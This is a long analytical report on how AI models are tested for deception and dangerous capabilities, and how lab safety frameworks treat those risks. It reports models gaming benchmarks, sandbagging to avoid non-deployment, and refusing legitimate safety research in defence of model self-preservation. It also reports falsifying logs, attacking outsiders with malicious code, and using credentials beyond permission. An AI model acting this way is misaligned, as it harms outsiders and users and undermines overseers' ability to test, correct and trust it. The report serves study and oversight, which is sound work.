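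*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and contexts. This gives wider, more accurate margins of error than treating every run as independent.

### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary software behaves differently during a test only if somebody programs it to, but a language model can work out from its input that it is probably being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 doing this on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. The questions were oddly specific, and the model guessed which benchmark they came from. It then found the answer key and used it.

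Evaluation awareness can distort a deception test in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse if it concludes that its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt.

Reading a model's outputs is an unreliable way to detect awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers, looking for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. Given a random test prompt and a random ordinary one, the best version of this signal would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of this awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs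 would mention a test.

That study shows only that models carry the information, not that they act on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect on behaviour directly, as the rate of misconduct in test-like conditions minus the rate in conditions close to ordinary use. In their made-up example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If recognising tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25% and the claim is false.

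More test runs would not correct this error, because they would all have the same bias. But if a model deceived someone during a test, that still shows it can deceive people, whatever it believed about the situation. The evidence is weaker for claims about how often it does so, and weakest for claims that the rate is safely low, since a model would suppress misconduct if it suspected a test.

### OpenAI and Apollo's work on covert actions

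A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research gave direct evidence that awareness changes behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers measured "covert actions", which included lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or underperforming. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against such conduct, then tested the models in 26 setups covering more than 180 environments.

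With training, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the reasoning the models wrote before acting more explicit about the possibility of a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed this awareness and rarer if they added it. Some of the improvement, though not necessarily all of it, may therefore have been limited to tests.

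OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up found that o3's awareness of being tested had started earlier, during a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of samples in which the model recognised a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

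OpenAI also tracked a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it. In the log-falsification test, the model metagamed more even though its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

Between the end of that stage and o3's release, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI suggests that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it may have stopped writing the metagaming down. Over the same period, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in another test, in which the model learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. A company that published only the log test results would have reported an improvement and omitted this increase.

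### An alignment audit of Mythos 5

An alignment audit investigates whether a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions, and why. AISI carried one out after Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

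The auditors first recreated the moment before the attack. In long tasks like this one, software periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary. The auditors edited that summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it to assess the situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the auditors added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the auditors worded the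 question.

This is a serious problem for any test that consists of questions, such as Promptfoo's goal-misalignment plugin.

The auditors also collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to finish the task, but they had only indirect evidence.

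The next test put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. These attacks could involve fake identities, so they can include deceiving other people as well as overreach.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
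| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In the table, Opus 5.5's zero is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment.

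Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of samples, so its 60% is unlikely to be the result of behaving well when it suspected a test. But the 2% may be an undercount, because Anthropic says the model's awareness of evaluation is significant and "not always verbalized".

### Useful habits from security testing

Security testers are used to searching for rare triggers, and deception testing needs this skill. A tester is unlikely to see a one-in-a-million failure by waiting for it, but varying the pressure, the tools and the obstacles may reveal a situation where the failure is common. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, for example, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a future model, and later training seemed to suppress the sabotage. Adversarial prompts brought it back, but a random sample of ordinary requests might never have revealed it.

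When testers search for scenarios that produce misconduct, the resulting rate doesn't estimate how often misconduct happens elsewhere. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, Souly and colleagues selected the ten scenarios that had most often produced misconduct in early trials. Astra took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 26 of 50 samples (52%) from those scenarios. They are still useful for studying why it happens.

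Security people also insist on realistic conditions. For the sabotage study, AISI reconstructed the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked models to tell genuine sessions from ordinary tasks run in the replica. The best model got 62% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests fairly easily, because the tasks were unusually sensitive. A more realistic replica can't fix that, although a model doing equally sensitive work in real use might also mistake it for a test.

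Independent testing may be the most valuable of these habits. OpenAI built a test that gives an agent extremely hard hacking puzzles, with an easier but forbidden target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A reader who saw only this test would have concluded that the problem had gone away, but in AISI's test Astra did worse than Sol, attempting to deliver malicious code in 29% of samples against Sol's 6%.

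Independent testers may still lack enough time or access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It found verbalized awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Where security habits mislead

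A programmer who finds a missing permission check can add it and run the attack again. If the attack fails, that hole is probably closed. A model's tendency to mislead people may not be located in one part of the model, so training the model not to mislead in one case can leave it misleading people in similar ones. Even ordinary safeguards have this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round safety training.

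OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match its hacking test, so Astra's perfect score did not come just from patching that example. Astra's training did penalise cheating in other tasks, but its good behaviour on the test did not carry over to AISI's scenarios, which also involved hard hacking problems and forbidden targets. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that everything unlisted was out of scope, reduced misconduct in the ten worst scenarios from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49.

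The security field has a partial answer to this problem. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating AI flaws that nobody can fully fix as classes, and each specific attack as one instance of a class. A team that records "falsely reports completed work" as a class would keep testing for new versions of it after fixing the first.

A refusal counts as a pass in a jailbreak test, but it can hide a problem in a deception test. In AISI's sabotage study, two Claude models often refused outright to help with safety research, sometimes because they considered a model's self-preservation legitimate and worth protecting. A grader looking only for sabotage would pass these runs, even though the model had blocked legitimate safety work. A refusal also ends the run before the model has a chance to deceive anyone, so a test with many refusals provides less evidence about deception than its number of runs suggests.

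Asking for permission can look like good conduct too. In the ten worst scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission before a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the model treated that as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. A test of whether an email agent asks before deleting should also check what it does when the answer is unclear.

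The April sabotage study found no confirmed sabotage, but it cautions that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in later tests, Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Critics object that many deception tests are contrived. A tester invents a desperate situation, removes the honest options, and adjusts the story until the model misbehaves. The model may be role-playing in an obvious fiction. Sinha and colleagues based their low estimate of the risk from misalignment partly on this argument.

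Some test designs deserve this criticism. OpenAI's log test strongly pushed the model towards a goal, so its 95.2% misconduct rate is weak evidence of how an accountant's AI assistant would keep records. In 89% of runs in AISI's hacking scenarios, Astra's reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. If Astra attacked only because it knew that no real people were involved, the 32% in the audit overstates the danger.

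A model's belief that a situation is fake is a poor excuse for misconduct in a simulation, because it may reach the same belief about a real situation. The best evidence comes from events in July 2026. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations in 10 of AISI's 122 runs of one challenge. Mythos 5 wrongly described its human target as part of the exercise. However, the incident took place during a hacking test, so it is much better evidence about agents with hacking tasks than about agents that sort email.

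The objection seems only partly right. A contrived test cannot predict how often customers will meet a behaviour, but it can show that a model is capable of it and which conditions bring it out. Similarly, a crash test shows how a car holds up in a collision but doesn't estimate how often drivers crash.

Testers can also build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both models redo the final step of each with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). With 1,000 tasks, the expected counts would have been about 0.6 and 1.3, far too few to tell the models apart.

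Realism therefore requires a great many runs, and it was still incomplete. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. But nobody had designed the tasks to tempt it. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

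## What lab safety frameworks and system cards test

When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, an automated monitor flagged serious misconduct by GPT-6 Astra in 0.063% of them. Someone then had to decide whether that was too much, and a company that sets its limit after seeing the result will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Labs write safety frameworks to settle such questions in advance. In a framework, a developer names severe harms, describes the test results that would worry it, and commits to act if a model produces them. Twelve companies had published one by the time METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

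These policies are directly relevant to the claim that security teams omit some risks, because a product red team that never asks about pathogens is much less worrying if another team at the same company does.

### From a severe harm to a release decision

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shows the steps. The company first names a harm, such as someone using a model to develop a biological weapon. It then describes four levels of ability:

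| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Offers nothing beyond public information |
| Medium | Gives some help to a PhD-level expert with a known threat |
| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with a general science education with a known one |
| Critical | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

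Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks, in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and looks more closely only at those with frontier-level abilities. It picks benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. It repeats the screen at several points in training and at least every six months.

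The closer look is a capability test. Testers may train the model further on the dangerous task, connect it to tools, or have several copies work together. They try to account for the resources that attackers in the threat model would have. The resulting rating describes the model without safeguards. Microsoft can release a model with a low or medium rating under its ordinary rules. A high or critical rating calls for protections, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring for abuse, or limiting access to trusted users. Testers then rate the model again with the protections in place. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough.

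A typical product red-team exercise covers only the end of this process, because it starts with the guarded product.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This is sensible because thieves could steal an unreleased model and OpenAI's staff may already be using it.

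### Putting numbers on a threshold

Words such as "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses more numbers. Meta first tests hacking with simple challenges that have one target and minimal defences, and measures how likely the model is to solve a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If that likelihood is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and doesn't need to test further.

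If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model with only about a 13% chance on each attempt reaches 75%. The rule is therefore cautious, because a model can trigger closer testing while failing roughly seven out of eight attempts at simple challenges.

A model that reaches the threshold gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta delays deployment until it has run more realistic tests. For example, a complete attack on a corporate-scale network that sets off no alerts from standard defences would confirm the rating.

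Meta also gives an example of a passing score for safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of questions that includes information useful for biological weapons, a model with safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% under a typical range of adversarial attacks. The second threshold would probably startle a security tester, because it allows unsafe answers to up to 60% of the attacked requests. Meta may set a higher bar for riskier models or deployments, and one unsafe answer is far from enough to make a weapon, but a patient attacker could keep trying until they had enough answers.

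### Which risks have thresholds

All the frameworks are company policies, so a threshold is "binding" here only if crossing it requires the company, under its own rules, to add protections or withhold the model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI sorts risks into two groups. The tracked group covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, for which there are established safety protocols. The research group covers risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand well or can't evaluate properly, including models that copy themselves, bypass safety mechanisms or deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging).

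Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". In version 3, these covered misuse, AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, merged the misalignment and AI research categories, according to an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* defines a critical threshold as a capability that could significantly harm the public "if misused". Its thresholds cover three areas: weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research.

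| Company | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attack | AI research | Deception | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Binding | Binding | Binding | Research category: sandbagging | Research category: replication, bypassing safety mechanisms |
| Google DeepMind | Binding, as misuse | Binding, as misuse | Binding | Under misalignment | Binding, as misalignment |
| Meta | Binding | Binding | Binding, under loss of control | Binding, under loss of control | Binding |
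| Microsoft | Binding | Binding | Binding, under autonomy | Named, under loss of control | Tracked, no threshold yet |
| Amazon | Binding | Binding | Binding | No threshold | No threshold |

All five companies have binding thresholds for weapons and hacking, where the usual danger is a person misusing the model. The companies differ on the risks in the two right-hand columns, where the danger comes from the model itself.

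Meta has the most detailed approach to these risks. It defines loss of control strictly, as a situation in which people can't feasibly regain the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It therefore tests for failures in two abilities that would normally prevent this: evaluating a model before release and monitoring it afterwards.

According to Meta, evaluation could fail if AI speeds up development so much that new behaviours appear faster than testers can examine them, or if a model's behaviour in tests stops predicting its behaviour in use. Monitoring could fail if a model disables its monitors or learns to look compliant whenever it is monitored. Three of these four scenarios could involve deception, so Meta's framework includes it as a cause of lost control, although deception has no category of its own.

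OpenAI's two frameworks treat loss of control differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The older Preparedness Framework treats the main components of loss of control as research topics. OpenAI (2026) describes the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements, and says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

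Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into the table. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has main sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It moves its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix. A risk report can discuss deception without anyone having to choose a number for it, but readers have a harder time telling in advance which result would stop a release.

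### What falls between the two approaches

Meta includes a harm in its framework only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Microsoft similarly limits its framework to threats to national security and large-scale public safety. These are reasonable limits for a policy that can halt a model's development.

The frameworks exclude an agent that empties its user's mailbox. A product red team could miss this failure because no attacker caused it, and a framework team could set it aside because nobody died. Both companies say other internal processes handle lesser harms, and those may work well. But someone needs to be responsible for small, accidental losses that neither team covers, and agents probably cause far more of these than catastrophes.

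Security also influences the remedies. Microsoft calls protecting its models from theft the "first priority" of its framework, and it requires red teams to imitate thieves when testing high-risk models. This is a good response to a model that could help build a weapon, because a thief could remove its refusals. It does little about a model that misleads its developers, who have legitimate access.

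### Why deception is hard to give a threshold

A weapons threshold concerns what a model can do, so testers who worry that they have underestimated the model can give it better tools and test it again. A deception threshold must also concern what the model tends to do, since a model that could lie skilfully but never does is no threat.

Meta and Microsoft both handle this partly by treating the tendency as an ability. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's "ability to undermine effective human control", and Meta lists a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested and adjust its outputs accordingly. Evaluators can measure such abilities by asking the model to use them. A low score is reassuring, but a high score is much less informative because many capable models may be able to do these things without being inclined to.

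Deception can also undermine the other thresholds. Every capability rating assumes that the model performed as well as it could, but a framework may give it an incentive to underperform, because a high score can delay its release. OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed deliberately in a test that gave it this incentive. OpenAI lists this behavior, called sandbagging, among its research categories, yet its ratings for weapons and hacking all depend on models not doing it.

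Meta tries to address this by keeping some evaluations away from the teams that train its models. It also accounts for whether a model can recognise a test and change its answers. These precautions should help, but it is hard to tell from what a model writes whether it has recognised a test.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did choose a number. Its August 2025 framework set a limit of 50% on a model's dishonesty rate in a test called MASK. The following week, xAI announced the release of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card gave a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions what analysis of loss of control could leave out coding agents. The objection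 is a good one, since a coding agent that reports false results can do more damage than a chatbot that flatters its user. The limit was also extremely generous, and xAI still released a model that exceeded it.

xAI has since revised its policy. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) lists loss of control among its risk domains, alongside offensive cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

### What system cards report

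Frameworks describe what a company intends to test, and system cards describe what it tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reaches the top level of the coverage scale for deception because it reports how often the model falsified data labels for Apollo Research. That card and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 both reach the top level for actions outside the model's authority, which are part of loss of control.

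The report on Meta's open-weight Code World Model is less complete because it doesn't give the result of its honesty assessment. This omission is more serious for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. Under its current framework, Meta promises that future reports will cover scheming, controllability and resistance to attacks, and will explain any redactions as far as it safely can. A report that did so would earn the top grade on deception.

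Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra's hacking ability on real software and hardware, comparing it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's labels don't seem to match what is difficult for models. Any framework that uses difficulty labels to set a threshold could have the same problem.

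The table puts the hacking result next to the results on deception and overreach from earlier tests.

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: solving hard hacking challenges | 17% | 39% | Irregular |
| Deception: falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research |
| Overreach: serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI |
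| Overreach: attacking a forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Overreach: trying to deliver malicious code to outsiders | 6% | 29% | UK AI Security Institute |

Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, and its conduct improved in every row except AISI's. The rows use different situations, so an average across them would not be meaningful.

Hacking is a tracked category in OpenAI's framework, so the company must act on a high score in the first row when it decides whether to release a model. No tracked category covers the other four rows, so the framework has no such rule for a high rate of falsification, for example. OpenAI may well have weighed those results anyway before releasing Astra, and publishing them lets outsiders object.

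Meta tests its models for prompt injection, measuring how easily hidden instructions can hijack them in common agent uses, and deploys filters against these attacks. It discusses the tests under cybersecurity but gives no rate of successful injection that would raise a model's risk rating. This is an unusual case in which the product red team covers a gap in the framework. Such an attack mainly endangers the customer whose agent it hijacks, so a company could reasonably leave it to product security.

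### Where hacking brings the two approaches together

A cyber capability test has the model carry out the attack rather than defend against it, as it would in a product red-team exercise. Much of the rest is familiar to security people, who know how to build a realistic network, what a competent intruder would try, and how to tell whether the intruder got in. Success is also easy to verify, unlike in a test of whether a model is honest.

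AISI's hardest test so far, Zero Energy, is a good example of this overlap. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. AISI did not plant a route into the network.

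AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed AISI's test with a small, weakly defended network until April. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

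The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe the versions that customers use.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent updates.
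- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. But AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could each have improved the models' results.

The result was still strong, and it is relevant to the frameworks' thresholds. OpenAI has announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability under its framework, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The result wouldn't settle whether a model is high-risk under Meta's rules, because Meta's example of a high-risk result requires an attack that sets off no alerts, and AISI's network had nobody to respond to alerts.

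This test measured capability, so it doesn't show whether the models would break into a network while doing some other job. UK AISI examined that in separate simulations of unsanctioned attacks, where GPT-6 Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models. The two findings are more worrying together, because an agent that tends to overstep does more harm if it is also skilled at breaking into networks.

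Security methods may therefore transfer less well to other AI risks than their use in hacking tests suggests. Security teams can contribute a lot to a hacking test, somewhat less to a biology test, and much less to a test of whether a model tells the truth when nobody is watching.

### Two testing tracks at Microsoft

Microsoft has both a frontier framework and a product red team, so it is a useful case for checking whether one kind of testing replaces the other.

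| | Product red team | Frontier framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Mostly apps, features and other software around a model | Microsoft's most advanced models, and models it has substantially retrained |
| Main concern | Realistic harm from a product | Threats to national security and large-scale public safety |
| Safeguards during tests | Usually on | Off for the first rating, then on |
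| Hacking | Ways to attack the product | What the model could do to other systems |
| Weapons | Named in its published account | Four-level threshold |
| Loss of control | Attackers who get agents to bypass approval | Tracked, with no threshold yet |

The weapons row weakens the case that Microsoft overlooks dangerous capabilities. Its product red team has published little about them, but a separate company process requires tests for them.

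Microsoft added loss of control to its framework in February 2026 and is still researching how to test for it before release and how much of the risk to accept. The red team's list of agent failures from June is nearly all about attacks. So, on the public record, neither track has an established test for an agent that escapes control without an attacker, though both have named the possibility.

The two tracks may also leave a gap. Microsoft screens models that it retrains with more than a third of the computing power used to build the original, as well as models that fall under certain laws. A product that uses another company's model with only light changes could fall outside this screening, leaving Microsoft to rely on that company's tests. The framework calls for developers and product teams to share information about each model's limits. This is the right remedy if the information arrives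 in time and someone reads it.

None of this shows that the product team took resources from the frontier team. Microsoft's framework includes adversarial testing and open-ended red teaming, so the two teams may share people and tools.

### Agents that only the labs use

Product red teams test what customers will get, but AI companies also use agents internally, sometimes before any release. METR examined this internal use in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It studied the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring.

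The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. METR was judging what could happen, not reporting that it had. "Minimal" is an important limit, because starting a few hidden processes is much easier than keeping them going while people search for them.

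The finding still matters because it combines ability and motive, which most tests measure separately, with the chance of going unnoticed, which depends on the company's own systems. A product red team would be unlikely to investigate this because it involves no product or outside attacker. But the obvious precautions are security measures. A company that knows what is running on its servers, who started it and which credentials it uses would have a good chance of noticing a rogue deployment.

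Some frameworks now cover internal use. Meta says it will regularly assess catastrophic risks from its own use of frontier models and, where appropriate, send summaries to the authorities. OpenAI's Critical level applies before release as well. A framework that took effect only at launch would not cover the pre-release period that worried METR.

### Who checks the labs

Critics object that frameworks prove little because companies write them, run the tests and grade the results. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework". At Meta, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation process. That officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either can approve a deployment. For critical-risk models, Meta promises to protect model weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Executives also make the final decision at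 Microsoft, though experts outside the development team decide whether to bring in external evaluators.

Outside ratings partly support the critics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often depended on terms such as "severe" that had no measurable definition. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their protections against loss of control were mostly descriptions of open research.

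Several companies have rewritten their policies since then, so the scores are out of date. Microsoft now describes open-ended red teaming and horizon scanning for new risks, and Meta holds workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes. But Microsoft's weapons threshold still depends on the word "meaningful", and its section on loss of control still describes research. The review of Google DeepMind's version 3.1 calls it an improvement overall, but says the governance section is thin and the company still relies on its own judgement with limited outside accountability.

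Some outsiders have had much better access. When METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided the unredacted text and a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees. Anthropic's current policy has a section on external review that covers how to select reviewers and what access they get. Independent tests can also correct a developer's results, as AISI's did for Astra.

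However, outside reviewers can't stop a company from changing its own rules or reverse the change. They can point it out, as GovAI did with Anthropic's policy. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. GovAI notes that the policy kept such elements through version 2.2, before the substantial rewrite of February 2026.

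## Whether budgets and mandates shift testing effort

Companies publish their safety policies, but they usually decide in private how many people work on each kind of test. The strict claim that one kind of testing crowds out another is about those private decisions.

### The crowding-out argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Organisations have limited money, staff and computing time for testing AI.
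2. Security testing draws on the same pool as testing for deception and dangerous capabilities.
3. Customers and regulators reward security testing more.
4. So security testing grows and the other kinds shrink.

The conclusion also depends on the total testing budget not growing much. Suppose a lab spends $6 million a year on security testing and $4 million on other tests, then doubles the total to $20 million and raises security's share from 60% to 75%. Security testing now gets $15 million and the other tests get $5 million, which is $1 million more than before despite their smaller share. At the old share, they would have received $8 million. A critic could fairly call the $3 million difference a loss, but would have to guess what the lab would otherwise have done.

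The best evidence would be a lab's spending on each kind of test over several years. Mandates, job adverts and published tests are weaker evidence because they don't show how many hours people spent on each kind of test.

### Whether the pool is limited and shared

Testing resources seem scarce. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes total investment in AI safety as "minuscule" compared with investment in research on making models more capable. Government spending also varies widely. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) puts the US testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

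Computing time is scarce too. UK AISI has built optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, so that computing power can go where uncertainty is still high. Working with Irregular, it also found that evaluators need to let models read and write very large amounts of text to see what the models can do in hacking tests. If hacking tests keep needing more computing power, they could leave less for other tests, even if nobody decides to cut those.

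The pool of funding can grow, though. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a British-led fund, had £27 million for alignment research, including money from outside partners, and had chosen its first 60 projects. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists "potential loss of control" among the risks this money is meant to address. So an institute named for security helped raise new money for a different kind of risk.

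The two kinds of testing share some resources more than others. A virologist who writes questions about lab work is unlikely to switch to looking for prompt injection, but engineers can switch more easily. Wang and colleagues point out that testing an agent takes a "huge engineering lift", because someone has to build the fake websites, virtual machines and network traffic. The same engineers could build a simulated office for a prompt-injection test or a deception test. Outside testers may also have to choose between the two kinds of testing because they have only a few days with a model before release, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra.

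### What customers pay for

A bank that buys an AI assistant will lose money if a scammer hijacks it, so the bank gains much more from testing for hijacking than from testing whether the underlying model would sabotage safety research. Large security companies have bought start-ups that test and protect AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. OpenAI also favors security in its bug bounties, with a far higher top reward for security flaws than for safety problems.

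This is decent but limited evidence that customers reward security testing. Some deception costs customers money directly, as when a coding agent says it ran checks that it skipped, so customers might well pay to test for it. Also, if companies will pay for product testing anyway, charities and governments can spend their grants on research that no customer would buy.

### Scale's roadmap

Wang and colleagues work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models. They argue that red teams should prioritize product specifications and realistic threats over "abstract social biases or ethical principles". They say that because safety research has so little money, red teaming should go where it produces the most useful feedback for the least cost.

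Testers often confuse models, products and systems. A model is the trained network, a product is an application built on it, and a system is the product together with its users, monitoring and surroundings. What counts as harmful depends on the product. A tool for novelists might reasonably write a violent scene that a maths tutor for children should refuse. A red team therefore needs a written specification before it can say whether an output is a failure.

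They also want tests to model realistic attackers. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot can't send unlimited hostile prompts, because the company may notice and ban the account. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it, which usually breaks its safeguards, so testing such a model only with clever prompts is unrealistic. They also warn against trusting scores. A team that tries only one jailbreak, which works, will report a 100% failure rate, while a team that also tries 99 useless ones will report 1%, though the model is equally vulnerable.

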